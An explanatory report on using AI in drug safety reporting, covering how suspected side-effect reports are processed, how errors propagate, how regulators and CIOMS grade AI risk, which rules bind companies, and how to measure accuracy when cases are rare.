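# Reliability and robustness of AI in drug safety reporting

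## How are suspected side effects reported, and what does AI do with the reports?

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harmful effects of medicines and vaccines. Much of it happens after a medicine goes on sale, because clinical trials are too small to reveal every side effect. A trial of 3,000 people, for example, will probably miss a reaction that affects one patient in 20,000. Regulators and drug companies therefore collect safety reports, formally called individual case safety reports (ICSRs), each of which records one patient's suspected reaction to a medicine. The person who sends the report does not have to prove that the medicine caused the reaction.

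Regulators and companies receive very large numbers of reports. EudraVigilance, the European Union database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), holds more than 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*. One case can have several reports because follow-up reports add new details to the first. In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it receives about 6 million reports a year, a figure that covers devices, food and tobacco as well as drugs and vaccines. For drugs and biological products alone, the figure was over 2 million a year in 2022, according to *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*, training slides by FDA official Suranjan De. Sanofi processes over 600,000 report versions a year, and its volume grows by 5 to 20% annually, according to *Business transformation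 must precede AI implementation*, a trade article in European Pharmaceutical Manufacturer by a supplier to Sanofi.

### From a doctor's email to a safety report

Suppose a family doctor in Porto sees a 67-year-old woman whose skin and eyes have turned yellow. She began a new blood-pressure tablet three weeks ago and finished a course of antibiotics last week. Blood tests show liver injury, and she spends four days in hospital. The doctor stops the tablet and emails its manufacturer in Portuguese.

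The doctor could also have written to the national regulator. Writing to the manufacturer works because companies must pass such letters on. The FDA, for example, requires this when a manufacturer hears of a reaction from a patient or health professional.

To count as a valid report, the email must contain four elements: an identifiable reporter (the doctor), an identifiable patient (an age and sex can be enough), a suspected drug (the tablet) and a suspected reaction (the liver injury). If one is missing, the company has to ask for it. Because the requirement is fixed, a simple program can check it. In *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* (2026), Wu, Xu and two colleagues, who all work for the FDA, count this check among the tasks best suited to automation. The check can confirm that the suspected-drug field is filled in, but not that it names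 the right drug.

The finished report has two parts, structured fields and a narrative. The structured fields hold short, standard entries that a computer can count. According to *A disproportionality analysis on proprotein convertase subtilisin/kexin type 9 inhibitors and hypersensitivity*, a study that used the FDA's public data files, they cover details of the patient, each drug and its suspected role, the reactions, the outcome, the type of reporter, the dates of treatment and the reason for it. The narrative is free text that describes events in order, in this case the tablet, the antibiotic, the yellow skin, the blood tests and the recovery after the tablet was stopped. It contains most of what an expert needs to judge the case.

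A report's narrative and its structured fields do not always agree. De's slides show a report whose narrative described treatment with inetetamab while the structured field named inotuzumab, a different cancer drug. Other reports gave the patient's age or sex in the narrative but left those fields empty, or dated the reaction before the treatment.

### The steps, and how a mistake travels

The first step is **intake**, where a person or a program has to recognise that the Porto email describes a suspected reaction and then extract the facts. If software files the email as a routine product question, no later step can repair the mistake, because there is no report to check. A wrong fact is easier to correct, but it carries into later steps. For example, if the jaundice is dated a day before the first tablet, whoever judges causality will see a reaction that began before the patient took the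 drug.

**Translation** comes next, because the company's central safety team works in English. The doctor wrote that the patient had never had liver disease. If the translation drops the word "never", it will still read naturally, but her record will wrongly include a history of liver disease, which will later look like another possible cause of her illness.

**Coding** turns the doctor's words into standard terms. Reactions are coded using MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators and companies share. If a coder enters the term for yellow skin but leaves out liver injury, the entry is accurate, but a search for liver injury will not find the case. Drug names also need coding and are easy to confuse. De gives the example of Acidex, a brand name that can mean omeprazole or ranitidine, and of a report that listed sulfamethoxazole and trimipramine as one combined product. No such product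 exists. Sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, is usually combined with trimethoprim, while trimipramine is an antidepressant.

**Duplicate detection** looks for separate records of the same event in the same patient. The hospital in Porto may well have reported her to the Portuguese regulator, which would put two records of her on their way to the European database. Software compares age, sex, dates, drugs and reactions. If an earlier coding error made the two records name different drugs, the software can miss the duplicate and the patient is counted twice. It can also wrongly merge the records of two different patients. Companies sometimes create duplicates while trying to improve reports. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes a regulator's plea that they stop downloading reports and resubmitting "improved" versions with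 no new information.

**Seriousness** determines how quickly a report must be sent. Regulators class a reaction as "serious" if, for example, it kills, threatens life, disables or puts the patient in hospital, so the four days in hospital make this one serious. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* explains that a manufacturer must send the FDA an expedited report when a reaction is serious and the product's labelling does not describe it. De's slides call these 15-day reports and show that the FDA's drug database took in serious reports from manufacturers generally but non-serious ones only for newer products. Wrongly labelling a reaction "non-serious" can therefore delay a report on a new drug, and may keep a report on an old one out of the database.

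**Triage** sorts the reports so that experts read the most important first. If it places the Porto case low in the queue, an expert reads the case late, and the company also asks the doctor about the blood tests later, when good answers are harder to get.

**Causality assessment** means judging how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. According to *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, the plan for a review of the field, assessors in clinics, companies and regulatory agencies mostly use clinical judgement, alone or with a standard scale. In this case the assessor has to judge whether the tablet or the antibiotic is the more likely cause, and needs the dates of both. An error in either date can reverse the verdict, and a later reader may set the case aside if the verdict is "unlikely".

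**Signal detection** looks across many reports. A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and a reaction that deserves investigation. The usual statistical method, disproportionality analysis, asks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all others. One version, the proportional reporting ratio, is a single division:

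PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that pair the drug with the reaction, *b* the drug's other reports, *c* the reports of the reaction with other drugs, and *d* all remaining reports. Suppose the new tablet has 400 reports, of which 8 mention liver injury (2%), against 5,000 of 500,000 for other drugs (1%). The ratio is 2. If four of those eight patients each have an undetected duplicate report, the count becomes 12 in 404, and the ratio rises to almost 3. If coders instead filed three of the eight reports under yellow skin, the ratio falls to 1.25, which is hard to tell from no link. The formula is correct in each case, but the result doesn't show the errors made several steps earlier.

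A high ratio is only a reason to investigate further. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential signals, and its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that listing a drug means the agency is evaluating a possible risk, not that it has found one.

### Why the data are poor

Even if every step went perfectly, the reports would be a weak basis for statistics, because reporting is voluntary for health professionals in the United States and most reactions are never reported. An opinion article published in The Scientist after the FDA reorganised its databases in 2026 gives a rough expert estimate that about 10% of reactions are reported, though the share surely varies from drug to drug.

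Who reports, and when, depends on more than the drug's effects. The Scientist's article describes bursts of reports after press coverage, which can be mistaken for a signal. De adds that lawsuits, a product's time on the market and the type of drug also influence reporting. Reports also surged during the pandemic, mostly because of vaccines.

The databases also do not record how many people took each drug. If a drug with 10 million users has 200 reports and a drug with 100,000 users has 50, the first has four times as many reports, but the second has 25 times as many per user. That rate cannot be calculated from the reports alone. Disproportionality analysis exists partly to work around the missing user counts. It compares shares of reports and does not estimate how common a reaction is.

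No one verifies most reports before they enter a database. During the pandemic, anti-vaccine groups cited raw counts of deaths from the US vaccine reporting system as deaths caused by vaccines. According to The Scientist, a national survey in August 2022 found that only about one in four US adults understood that such reports are unverified and that a death after vaccination may be unrelated to the vaccine.

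Better software can fix some of these problems, for example by finding duplicates or copying an age from the narrative into an empty field. It cannot recover a reaction that nobody reported or supply the missing number of people who took the drug. Poor data also hamper the software, because it is trained and tested on old reports. *Artificial intelligence and computational methods in the Asia-Pacific pharmacovigilance landscape* (2026), a systematic review, found that data quality and generalisability (sparse data, inconsistent datasets and unstructured narratives) were the most common difficulty in the studies it covered.

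### Rules, small models, large language models and agents

"AI" in drug safety reporting covers tools that have little in common. The simplest are rules written by people, such as "if the outcome is hospitalisation, mark the report serious". Rules are predictable and easy to inspect, but they fail on any wording their writers did not foresee. A related tool, robotic process automation, operates other programs through their screens as a clerk would, copying a report from one system to another.

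A small model learns one job from examples. Developers might train it on thousands of past reports with the reactions marked so that it can mark reactions in new ones. Wu and colleagues at the FDA write that such models are cheaper to run and easier to validate, and that their failures are more stable and easier to analyse. But each job needs its own large set of labelled examples, and a small model trained to spot duplicates cannot summarise a narrative.

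Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can do many jobs from written instructions, often without any examples. One model can summarise the Porto narrative, list the drugs in it and draft a letter to the doctor. But their output can change with the wording of the instructions. They can also leave out important details, and they are prone to hallucination, which means producing text that reads well but has no basis in the source. In a small FDA pilot by Wu and colleagues, a small model trained to mark safety concepts in narratives did this better than Llama-4, a general model. However, Llama-4 had no training specific to the task, and stronger models have since appeared.

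An agent is a language model that plans a series of actions and calls tools to carry them out. Given the Porto email, it might run the rule that checks the four minimum elements, look up the reaction in MedDRA, send the record to a small model that searches for duplicates, and then write a summary. Wu and colleagues favour this mixed design because the system can log every tool call, so a reviewer can find the step where something went wrong. However, a log does not show whether the model chose the right tool or gave it the right text.

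To assess how much of the work AI can take over, Wu and colleagues consider whether each task is "computable". A task is computable if people can define its inputs and outputs, specify the processing closely enough to trace it, and judge the result by reliable criteria. Completeness checks and duplicate detection come close to meeting these criteria. Causality assessment does not, because experts have never written down their reasoning in a form that a computer could follow. They want final decisions to stay under human oversight.

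### What regulators and companies use today

The broadest public survey is CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). CIOMS, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, is a Geneva body whose working group drew on regulators, companies and universities. It traces routine use back to the late 1990s, when regulators and monitoring centres began to screen their databases with disproportionality analysis, which it counts as a simple form of AI. Much of the later work, it found, was still experimental. The systems in routine use that it could document from public sources are these:

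| Task | Where it is in routine use |
|---|---|
| Coding of medicine names | VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database |
| Duplicate detection | VigiBase; the FDA's drug database |
| Triage of individual reports | Swedish Medical Products Agency; drug companies |
| Statistical triage for signals | Regulators, international organisations and drug companies |
| Predictive models for signals | VigiBase; Lareb, the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre |
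| Grouping of related reactions | VigiBase |
| Searching the scientific literature | EudraVigilance; Lareb |

In the CIOMS survey, large language models are mainly in early trials, for example to summarise narratives, draft follow-up letters or turn a reviewer's question into a database query.

The largest recent change came on 11 March 2026, when the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It replaces seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year to run. The old drug database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), moved into AEMS on the first day, and the agency planned to include all the products it regulates by the end of May. The public can now see reports in real time instead of once a quarter.

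The FDA's page about AEMS lists "AI-based redaction and digitization tools", which remove identifying details and turn documents into digital data. It lists "enhanced analytics" separately, without calling them AI, and does not indicate that AI in AEMS judges causality or detects signals. News coverage described AEMS more broadly as an AI system; a typical headline is Fox News' *FDA launches new AI-powered system to track drug and vaccine side effects*.

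FDA staff do have more general tools. Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, had reached more than 70% of them by December 2025, according to Mendez (2025), in *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*. That month the agency also gave all employees access to agents, for tasks that include the surveillance of products on the market. Use is voluntary, the FDA said. It has since begun to connect Elsa to a platform called HALO, which combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data, so that staff can query the data without uploading documents by hand, as the FDA announced in 2026. How often reviewers use any of this on safety reports is not public. (Anyone who searches the agency's website should know that it now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI, following an executive order, as the FDA (2026) explains.)

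Even less is public about companies, and the best evidence on how far they have automated is several years old. *Industry Perspective on Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Pharmacovigilance* (Kassekert, Grabowski and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys from 2019, 2020 and 2021 of the members of TransCelerate, an industry consortium. Over that period, companies moved from planning to piloting to real use, mainly with rule-based tools such as robotic process automation. Machine learning attracted more interest than deployment. The surveys predate the spread of large language models. Little newer evidence has replaced them, possibly because, as CIOMS suggests, companies largely rely on software from outside vendors, who do not publish how it works.

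## How reliable must the system be, and who decides?

A drug safety department that wants to use AI has to show that the system is both **valid** and **robust**. A valid system does its intended job within limits that people set beforehand, and a robust one keeps doing so when the data vary. For example, a program that looks for liver injuries in reports from hospital doctors is valid for that job if it misses no more injuries than its limit allows. It is not robust if it starts to miss many more once reports arrive from patients or in translation. CIOMS warns that even a system that was robust at launch can get worse through drift, a later change in the incoming data or in the model's behaviour.

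Both properties depend on a limit, and somebody has to choose it.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose two programs each sort 1,000 reports into serious and non-serious with 98% accuracy. Program A's 20 mistakes are non-serious reports labeled serious, so experts read 20 reports they could have skipped. Program B's 20 mistakes are serious reports labeled non-serious, and some of those may reach the regulator late. Few departments would accept Program B, even though it is as accurate as Program A.

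Duplicate detection has the same imbalance. Niklas Norén heads research at Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the global database VigiBase, and was a member of the CIOMS working group. In the centre's podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, he describes a missed duplicate as a nuisance that wastes an assessor's time. Wrongly removing an important report is less likely, but it could delay a signal or hide it.

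An accuracy figure for the software also doesn't account for the people who work with it. Norén describes simple rule-based duplicate finders that flag almost every true duplicate, but also flag a great many pairs that are not duplicates. Reviewers who have to read them all become desensitized and miss true duplicates. The software and reviewers together therefore have poor recall (the share of true duplicates found), even though the software's own recall is excellent.

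The same level of reliability can be good enough for one job and far too low for another, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would catch it in time.

### How the FDA grades risk

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance for industry, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, sets out seven steps for establishing whether a model can be trusted for a particular use. In the first three, the company assesses the risk. In the other four, it plans its tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

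**Step 1 is to define the question of interest**, the specific question or decision the model will help with. In the FDA's main example, a company is testing Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, so the question is which participants are low-risk.

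**Step 2 is to define the context of use**, the model's exact role and scope. The company has to describe what the model predicts, how people will use the output, and whether they will also use other evidence. For Drug A, the model sorts participants by baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and its output alone determines who goes home.

**Step 3 is the model risk**, which combines two ratings:

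- **Model influence** is how much the model's output contributes to the answer, compared with other evidence.
- **Decision consequence** is how bad the outcome would be if the answer were wrong. The FDA recommends considering both the severity of the harm and its probability.

Experts rate influence and consequence separately. For Drug A, influence is high because the decision depends on the model alone, and consequence is high because a participant could have a life-threatening reaction at home. The model risk is therefore high.

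In the FDA's other example, a camera system in a factory checks the fill level of every vial of Drug B. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch before release, so the system's influence is low and the overall risk is medium. A company usually can't change how harmful a wrong decision would be, but it can reduce the model's influence by adding independent evidence.

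The model's risk grade determines how much proof the company needs. The FDA expects stricter performance limits for a high-risk model and may ask for full details of the model, its data and its testing. It may ask for very little information about some low-risk models.

The FDA relies on experts at the company and the agency to judge what counts as "low", "medium" or "high", and attaches no numbers to these grades. Canadian government departments use a points system instead. According to CIOMS, they must complete a questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into use. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. The result places the system in one of four levels. A score is easier to audit than an expert's judgement, but people still had to decide how many points each answer is worth.

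### Two cases from drug safety

Neither of the FDA's examples involves safety reports, but the method carries over.

A duplicate finder looks for records that describe the same event in the same patient. In this example, the software searches the whole database and lists likely pairs, and a person examines each pair before merging it. It helps to grade the two possible errors separately.

Wrongly merging two reports could have serious consequences, because an important report would disappear from the count, but the software's influence is limited because a person makes the final decision. The software has a high influence on missed duplicates, because nobody examines a pair it did not list and, as Norén points out, no human could search VigiBase's 42 million reports. The consequences of a missed duplicate are small, though. An inflated count may lead experts to spend time on a false alarm,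 and CIOMS expects missed duplicates to have little or no effect on patient safety.

Neither error reaches the top grade. That changes if the software merges records without human approval, because its influence over wrong merges then also becomes high.

The question of interest for a filter that sets aside "non-serious" reports is which reports need no expert reading. If the software alone decides and nobody reads what it sets aside, its influence is as high as it can be. The consequence is also high, because a report of a hospital stay or death that the filter labels non-serious can miss its deadline and escape expert attention. Most single mistakes may do little harm, but CIOMS is concerned about the rare case in which mistakes delay the discovery of a very serious reaction to a drug that huge numbers of people take. The filter therefore belongs in the same high-risk grade as the Drug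 A model.

Checking a random sample of the set-aside reports, as the factory does with its vials, is less helpful for lowering the grade than a department might expect. If 1 in 500 set-aside reports is actually serious, a random sample of 100 will contain no serious reports about four times out of five (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Even when the sample contains one, the check corrects the handling of only that report.

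A more effective change is to let the filter decide only the order in which people read the reports. This reduces the filter's influence, but also the work it saves. CIOMS's advice for when a seriousness detector starts missing cases involves the same trade-off. It suggests that people review every report the software has labelled non-serious until they understand the fault and fix it.

### Errors that should never happen

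If a department sets a 1% limit on reports with wrong drug names, it accepts up to 100 such reports in every 10,000, whether the wrong name is a minor misspelling or a drug the patient never took.

A **never event** is an error that people define in advance as unacceptable and preventable. A single occurrence counts as a failure, even if the system performs well on average. The term comes from hospital care, where the standard example is surgery on the wrong part of the body. In drug safety, an obvious candidate is a language model inventing a drug name and writing it into a report.

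The two kinds of limit need different evidence. Testing can show that an error rate is probably below 1%, but it cannot show that an error will never happen. If a system makes no errors of a given kind in *n* independent tests, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without an invented drug name, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At a company that handles 600,000 report versions a year, as Sanofi does, that rate would produce 600 invented names a year. A department that will not accept any invented names therefore has to block them as well as test for them, for example with a guardrail that compares every drug name in the output with the source.

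This works only if a check can recognise the error. Omitting the word "never", as happened in the Porto translation, may do as much harm as inventing a drug name, but it leaves nothing in the sentence for a simple check to catch. A department can list such mistakes as never events, but it has no simple way to enforce the ban, so it still needs a limit on how often they occur and people to look for them.

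### As good as a person, or within a fixed limit?

Departments commonly set the limit on an error rate in one of two ways. They can require the system to do at least as well as the people who do the job now, or they can set a fixed limit that applies whether a person or a system does the work.

The case for the human standard is that people make mistakes too. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre interview, Norén argues that anyone who rejects AI because it might be wrong should first ask how often people are wrong in real working conditions, where they get hungry, bored and distracted. Suppose staff miss 4% of serious reports, the software misses 3%, and the department has a fixed limit of 1%. If the department rejects the software for exceeding the limit, it keeps the process that misses more reports.

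However, the human standard is hard to apply. Many departments may not know how often their own staff make mistakes, and a short test with fresh, attentive volunteers would overstate how accurate people usually are. For some tasks, such as searching all of VigiBase for duplicates, there is no human performance to compare with.

Patterns of error can also differ when error rates are equal. Twenty people tend to make scattered mistakes, while one program may repeat the same mistake on every similar report. If the errors in the software's 3% all concern one drug or come from one country, they could hide a safety signal that would still have been detectable at a 4% error rate with scattered mistakes.

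The law partly supports a fixed limit, because a company has the same reporting duties even when its staff are tired or its old process was poor. A fixed limit also prevents a department from using a weak baseline to justify a weak system, and an inspector can check compliance without first measuring human performance. However, the number may be arbitrary, and if no person or program can meet it, the limit only preserves the existing process, whatever its error rate.

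A department needs both standards, because comparison with people shows whether the change is an improvement, and a fixed limit shows whether the improved process is good enough. The fixed limit matters more as the consequences of a mistake grow. CIOMS leans towards combining the two. It wants departments to set their performance measures and acceptance criteria before testing, taking human performance into account.

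### What the CIOMS report asks for

CIOMS set up its working group in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the group later reorganised its draft around guiding principles. The public consultation in May and June 2025 drew more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations, according to an EMA official's presentation, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025). CIOMS published the final report on 4 December 2025 (CIOMS, *Working Group XIV* page).

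The first of the report's seven principles is a risk-based approach, which means precautions should increase with the risk. This shapes the other six because it determines how much testing, human checking and documentation a system needs. Those six cover human oversight, the system's validity and robustness, openness about how it works and performs, patients' privacy, fair treatment of different groups, and clear responsibility for the results.

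CIOMS wants the department to assess the risk of each AI system separately, considering the technology, the system's place in the process, how likely it is to fail, how easily someone would notice a failure, and how much harm would follow. CIOMS urges particular caution with generative models. Their output can vary from one run to the next, outsiders often can't tell what data trained them, and their hallucinations can be convincing enough to deceive a reviewer. When several agents work together, one agent's failure can spread to the rest.

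CIOMS advises departments to begin with heavy human checking after launch and to reduce it only as evidence of good performance builds up. They should keep monitoring the system, and if its performance falls, they can check more of its output, retrain it or withdraw it. CIOMS also wants a plan for keeping drug safety work going if the system fails altogether. Departments should record their risk assessment, acceptance criteria, test results and the conditions for tightening or relaxing checks.

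None of this has legal force. The report gives only its authors' views, even though some of them work for regulators, and Durand describes it as a broad framework rather than a detailed technical guide. The group avoided prescriptive rules because it expected them to go out of date quickly. That should help the report last, but its chapter on risk gives departments no limit for missed serious reports. The report carries weight because people from regulators, companies and universities agreed on it.

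### Which rules bind drug safety departments?

Most documents written specifically about AI in medicines are advisory. In the table below, the dates for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the status of EMA's paper comes from Henderson (2026), in *Regulating AI in drug discovery*. The entry for the FDA's draft is based on the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which listed no final version as of 20 October 2026.

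| Rule or document | Status in late 2026 | Does it bind drug safety departments? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws on safety reporting | In force | Yes |
| EU AI Act: staff knowledge of AI, transparency | Apply now | Yes, in the EU |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only if the system counts as high-risk |
| FDA draft guidance (January 2025) | Still a draft | No |
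| FDA and EMA joint principles (January 2026) | Published | No |
| EMA reflection paper | Final since September 2024 | No |
| CIOMS report (December 2025) | Published | No |

The most important binding rules apply whether or not a company uses AI. The FDA notes in its draft that companies remain responsible for safety surveillance and reporting whatever technology they use. If a company misses the 15-day deadline because a filter mislabeled a serious report, it is still responsible.

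Regulators can apply existing law to AI without a special AI law, as a recent manufacturing case shows. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI to write product specifications and procedures. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the agency treated the failure to review those documents as a violation of ordinary manufacturing rules. Those rules do not cover safety reports.

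The EU AI Act is a binding law that covers all sectors. Companies that use AI must already take measures to ensure their staff understand AI, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer a chatbot under their own brand have also had to tell people that they are talking to a machine. That would include a chatbot that collects reports of side effects.

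The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems and include risk controls, good data, activity logs and human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit checks and insurance pricing, and to 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Drug safety is not among the examples that Legal 500 gives, but that does not settle whether a drug safety system is high-risk. CIOMS advises companies to assess each system individually, with legal advice where needed.

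The advisory documents still suggest what regulators will probably look for. The joint FDA and EMA principles extend to safety work after a drug goes on sale, according to Jones Day's *EMA and FDA Align on Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026). One of the ten principles calls for evaluating the human and the AI together, which would expose the problem of reviewers becoming desensitized. EMA's reflection paper singles out uses with "high patient risk", where AI affects patient safety, and "high regulatory impact", where it substantially affects a regulator's decision.

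The FDA's draft would not be binding even in its final form, and its scope is open to some interpretation. It lists the processing of side-effect reports among the uses of AI that can support regulatory decisions, but excludes tools that only make internal work more efficient and do not affect patient safety. A company might claim that exclusion for a duplicate finder that only suggests possible matches, but could hardly claim it for a filter that leaves reports unread.

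More guidance may follow. The FDA's drug centre plans new guidance on the electronic submission of safety reports, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. However, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have raised doubts about the pace of its AI plans. In Europe, a Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would have EMA issue guidance on AI that also covers the monitoring of medicines on the market. That guidance would not be binding either, according to Ropes & Gray's *Black Boxes, White Coats and Red Tape* (2026).

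For now, the company makes most of these decisions itself. It grades the risk, sets the limits and decides whether the system has met them. The FDA notes that companies generally do not submit their drug safety procedures to the agency. They keep the documents and show them on request, for example during an inspection. By then, the system may have been handling reports for years.

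## How is accuracy measured when the important cases are rare and experts disagree?

A company that sets its own limits also has to measure whether its system meets them. In the usual test, experts label a set of reports, the system processes the same reports, and the testers count how often its results match the experts' labels. The score can mislead if few of the reports are the kind the system is meant to find, or if another group of experts would have labelled them differently.

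### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a program searches 10,000 safety reports for cases of liver injury. Experts have read all 10,000 and found 100 such cases, so the prevalence (the share of all reports that are of the kind sought) is 1%. Every report falls into one of four groups:

| | Experts found liver injury | Experts found none |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags the report | 95 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) |
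| Program does not flag it | 5 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) |

The common measures all come from these four counts:

- Recall, the share of real cases that the program finds, is TP / (TP + FN) = 95/100 = 95%.
- Specificity, the share of irrelevant reports that it correctly leaves alone, is TN / (TN + FP) = 9,405/9,900 = 95%.
- Precision, the share of flagged reports that are real cases, is TP / (TP + FP) = 95/590, or about 16%.
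- The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.28.

Overall accuracy is almost useless here. The program is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 reports, or 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 9,900, or 99%.

The F1 score is more informative than accuracy because it is low whenever either precision or recall is low. However, CIOMS points out that it gives equal weight to missed cases and false alarms. A program with 95% recall and 50% precision has an F1 score of 0.66, and so does a program with 50% recall and 95% precision, even though the second program misses half of the cases.

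### Why precision falls when cases are rare

Suppose the developers had tested the same program on 5,000 reports of liver injury and 5,000 other reports. With the same recall and specificity, it would flag 4,750 real cases and only 250 others, so its precision would be 95% instead of 16%. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

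The term "recall × prevalence" is the share of all reports that are true positives. The other term in the brackets is the share that are false positives. When cases are rare, there are so many irrelevant reports that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real cases. For a program with 95% recall and 95% specificity, the results are:

| Prevalence | Precision |
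|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A precision of 16% may be good enough. Experts would find 95 of the 100 cases by reading 590 reports instead of 10,000, or about six reports for each case they find.

Duplicate detection is much harder, because the software compares pairs of reports and almost no pairs match. CIOMS gives the example of a database of 1 million reports, 10% of which have a single duplicate. These reports form about 500 billion pairs, of which some 50,000 are duplicates, so the chance that a random pair matches is 1 in 10 million. A program with 99% recall and 99.99% specificity would find 49,500 of the duplicates but also raise 50 million false alarms, giving it a precision of about 0.1%.

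To reach a precision of about 50%, the developers would have to raise specificity from 99.99% to 99.99999%, which would mean a thousand times fewer false alarms.

Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) has built a duplicate finder for VigiBase. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) ran it on random pairs of drug reports until it had flagged 100 pairs, which took 20.5 billion pairs. A doctor on the team judged that 54 of the 100 were real duplicates. The program's precision was therefore just 54%, even though it raised only one false alarm for about every 450 million pairs.

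### When the test is easier than the job

A random sample usually contains too few rare cases to test a system well. If 1% of reports describe liver injury, a random sample of 1,000 includes about 10 such cases, and experts have to read all 1,000 reports to find them. Developers therefore often enrich the test set by raising the share of rare cases in it. CIOMS accepts the practice but wants developers to disclose it and examine its effects.

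Enrichment inflates precision because it raises the prevalence, as in the half-and-half test above. It can also inflate recall, depending on how the developers found the extra cases. Suppose that 80 of the 100 liver cases contain the word "liver", while the other 20 mention only yellow skin or abnormal blood tests. The program finds 76 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20, so its true recall is 80%. If the developers collected their test cases by searching for "liver", they left out the 20 harder cases and will measure a recall of 95%.

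Random sampling could never have given Barrett and colleagues enough duplicates, so they borrowed confirmed ones from regulators and national centres in four countries. One of the two American sets contained only duplicates that the FDA's software had found and a reviewer had confirmed, so it left out any that the software had missed. In most of the Dutch, Spanish and British pairs, one report gave the other's identification number. UMC's new program uses such links as evidence, which gave it an advantage on those sets. The team therefore measured recall again with the links switched off, and the program still found more of the drug duplicates in every set than the version it was meant to replace.

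Developers can avoid some of these distortions by measuring precision and recall on separate test sets. For precision, they run the system on a random sample and have experts check everything it flags. This saves time because experts don't review the rest, but without that review the developers can't measure recall. They also have to repeat or extend the check whenever they change the model.

Overlap between training and test data also inflates scores. In the simplest case, the same report appears in both because a duplicate went undetected. CIOMS also warns of a less obvious overlap, in which the reports are different but cover the same limited range of drugs and reactions. A model trained on reports about 50 drugs might learn that one drug's name usually goes with liver injury, without learning to recognise a description of liver injury. It would do well on new reports about those 50 drugs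 and worse on reports about a newly approved drug. Testers can check for this by keeping every report on certain drugs out of the training data and scoring the model on those drugs separately.

Developers can also unintentionally fit a system to its test by adjusting the design each time they see a score. CIOMS wants them to finalise the design before they open the test set. For signal detection, it recommends testing on signals that emerged in the past instead of side effects already on the label, because the two have different reporting patterns.

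### How much a perfect score proves

Even a well-chosen test set can be too small. The 3/n rule used earlier for invented drug names is an approximation. The exact limit on the error rate after *n* tests without an error is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 tests the limit is about 14%, for 100 tests about 3%, and for 300 tests about 1%.

For recall, *n* is the number of real cases in the test set, which may be far smaller than the number of reports. Suppose a department tests its system on 2,000 random reports, 20 of which describe liver injury, and the system finds all 20. The measured recall is 100%, but the true recall could be as low as 86%. To show that recall is at least 99%, the department would need about 300 cases with no misses. At a prevalence of 1%, experts would have to read about 30,000 random reports to find that many cases.

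The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and typical of those the system will process. Twenty reports about one drug from one hospital are much weaker evidence than twenty from different places.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on precision when every flagged pair in a sample is wrong. Barrett and colleagues checked UMC's older duplicate-detection program on two African countries where staff had noticed many false alarms. The doctor examined 15 flagged pairs from each country and found no real duplicates. With 0 out of 15, the true precision in each country could still be as high as 18%, far below the 41% the team measured for the older program across the whole database. In one of the countries, removing the older program's suspected duplicates would have deleted about 5,700 of 19,042 reports, compared with fewer than 300 for the new program. The overall precision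 figure did not show that the older program was nearly useless for these countries.

### Reading the errors one by one

*Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, October 2025) proposes a general method for judging AI that looks for rare events. The method covers how developers define the problem and build the test set, whether their statistics account for prevalence, how robust the system is, and how it will fit into people's work. The paper includes a checklist for organisations that buy or develop such systems.
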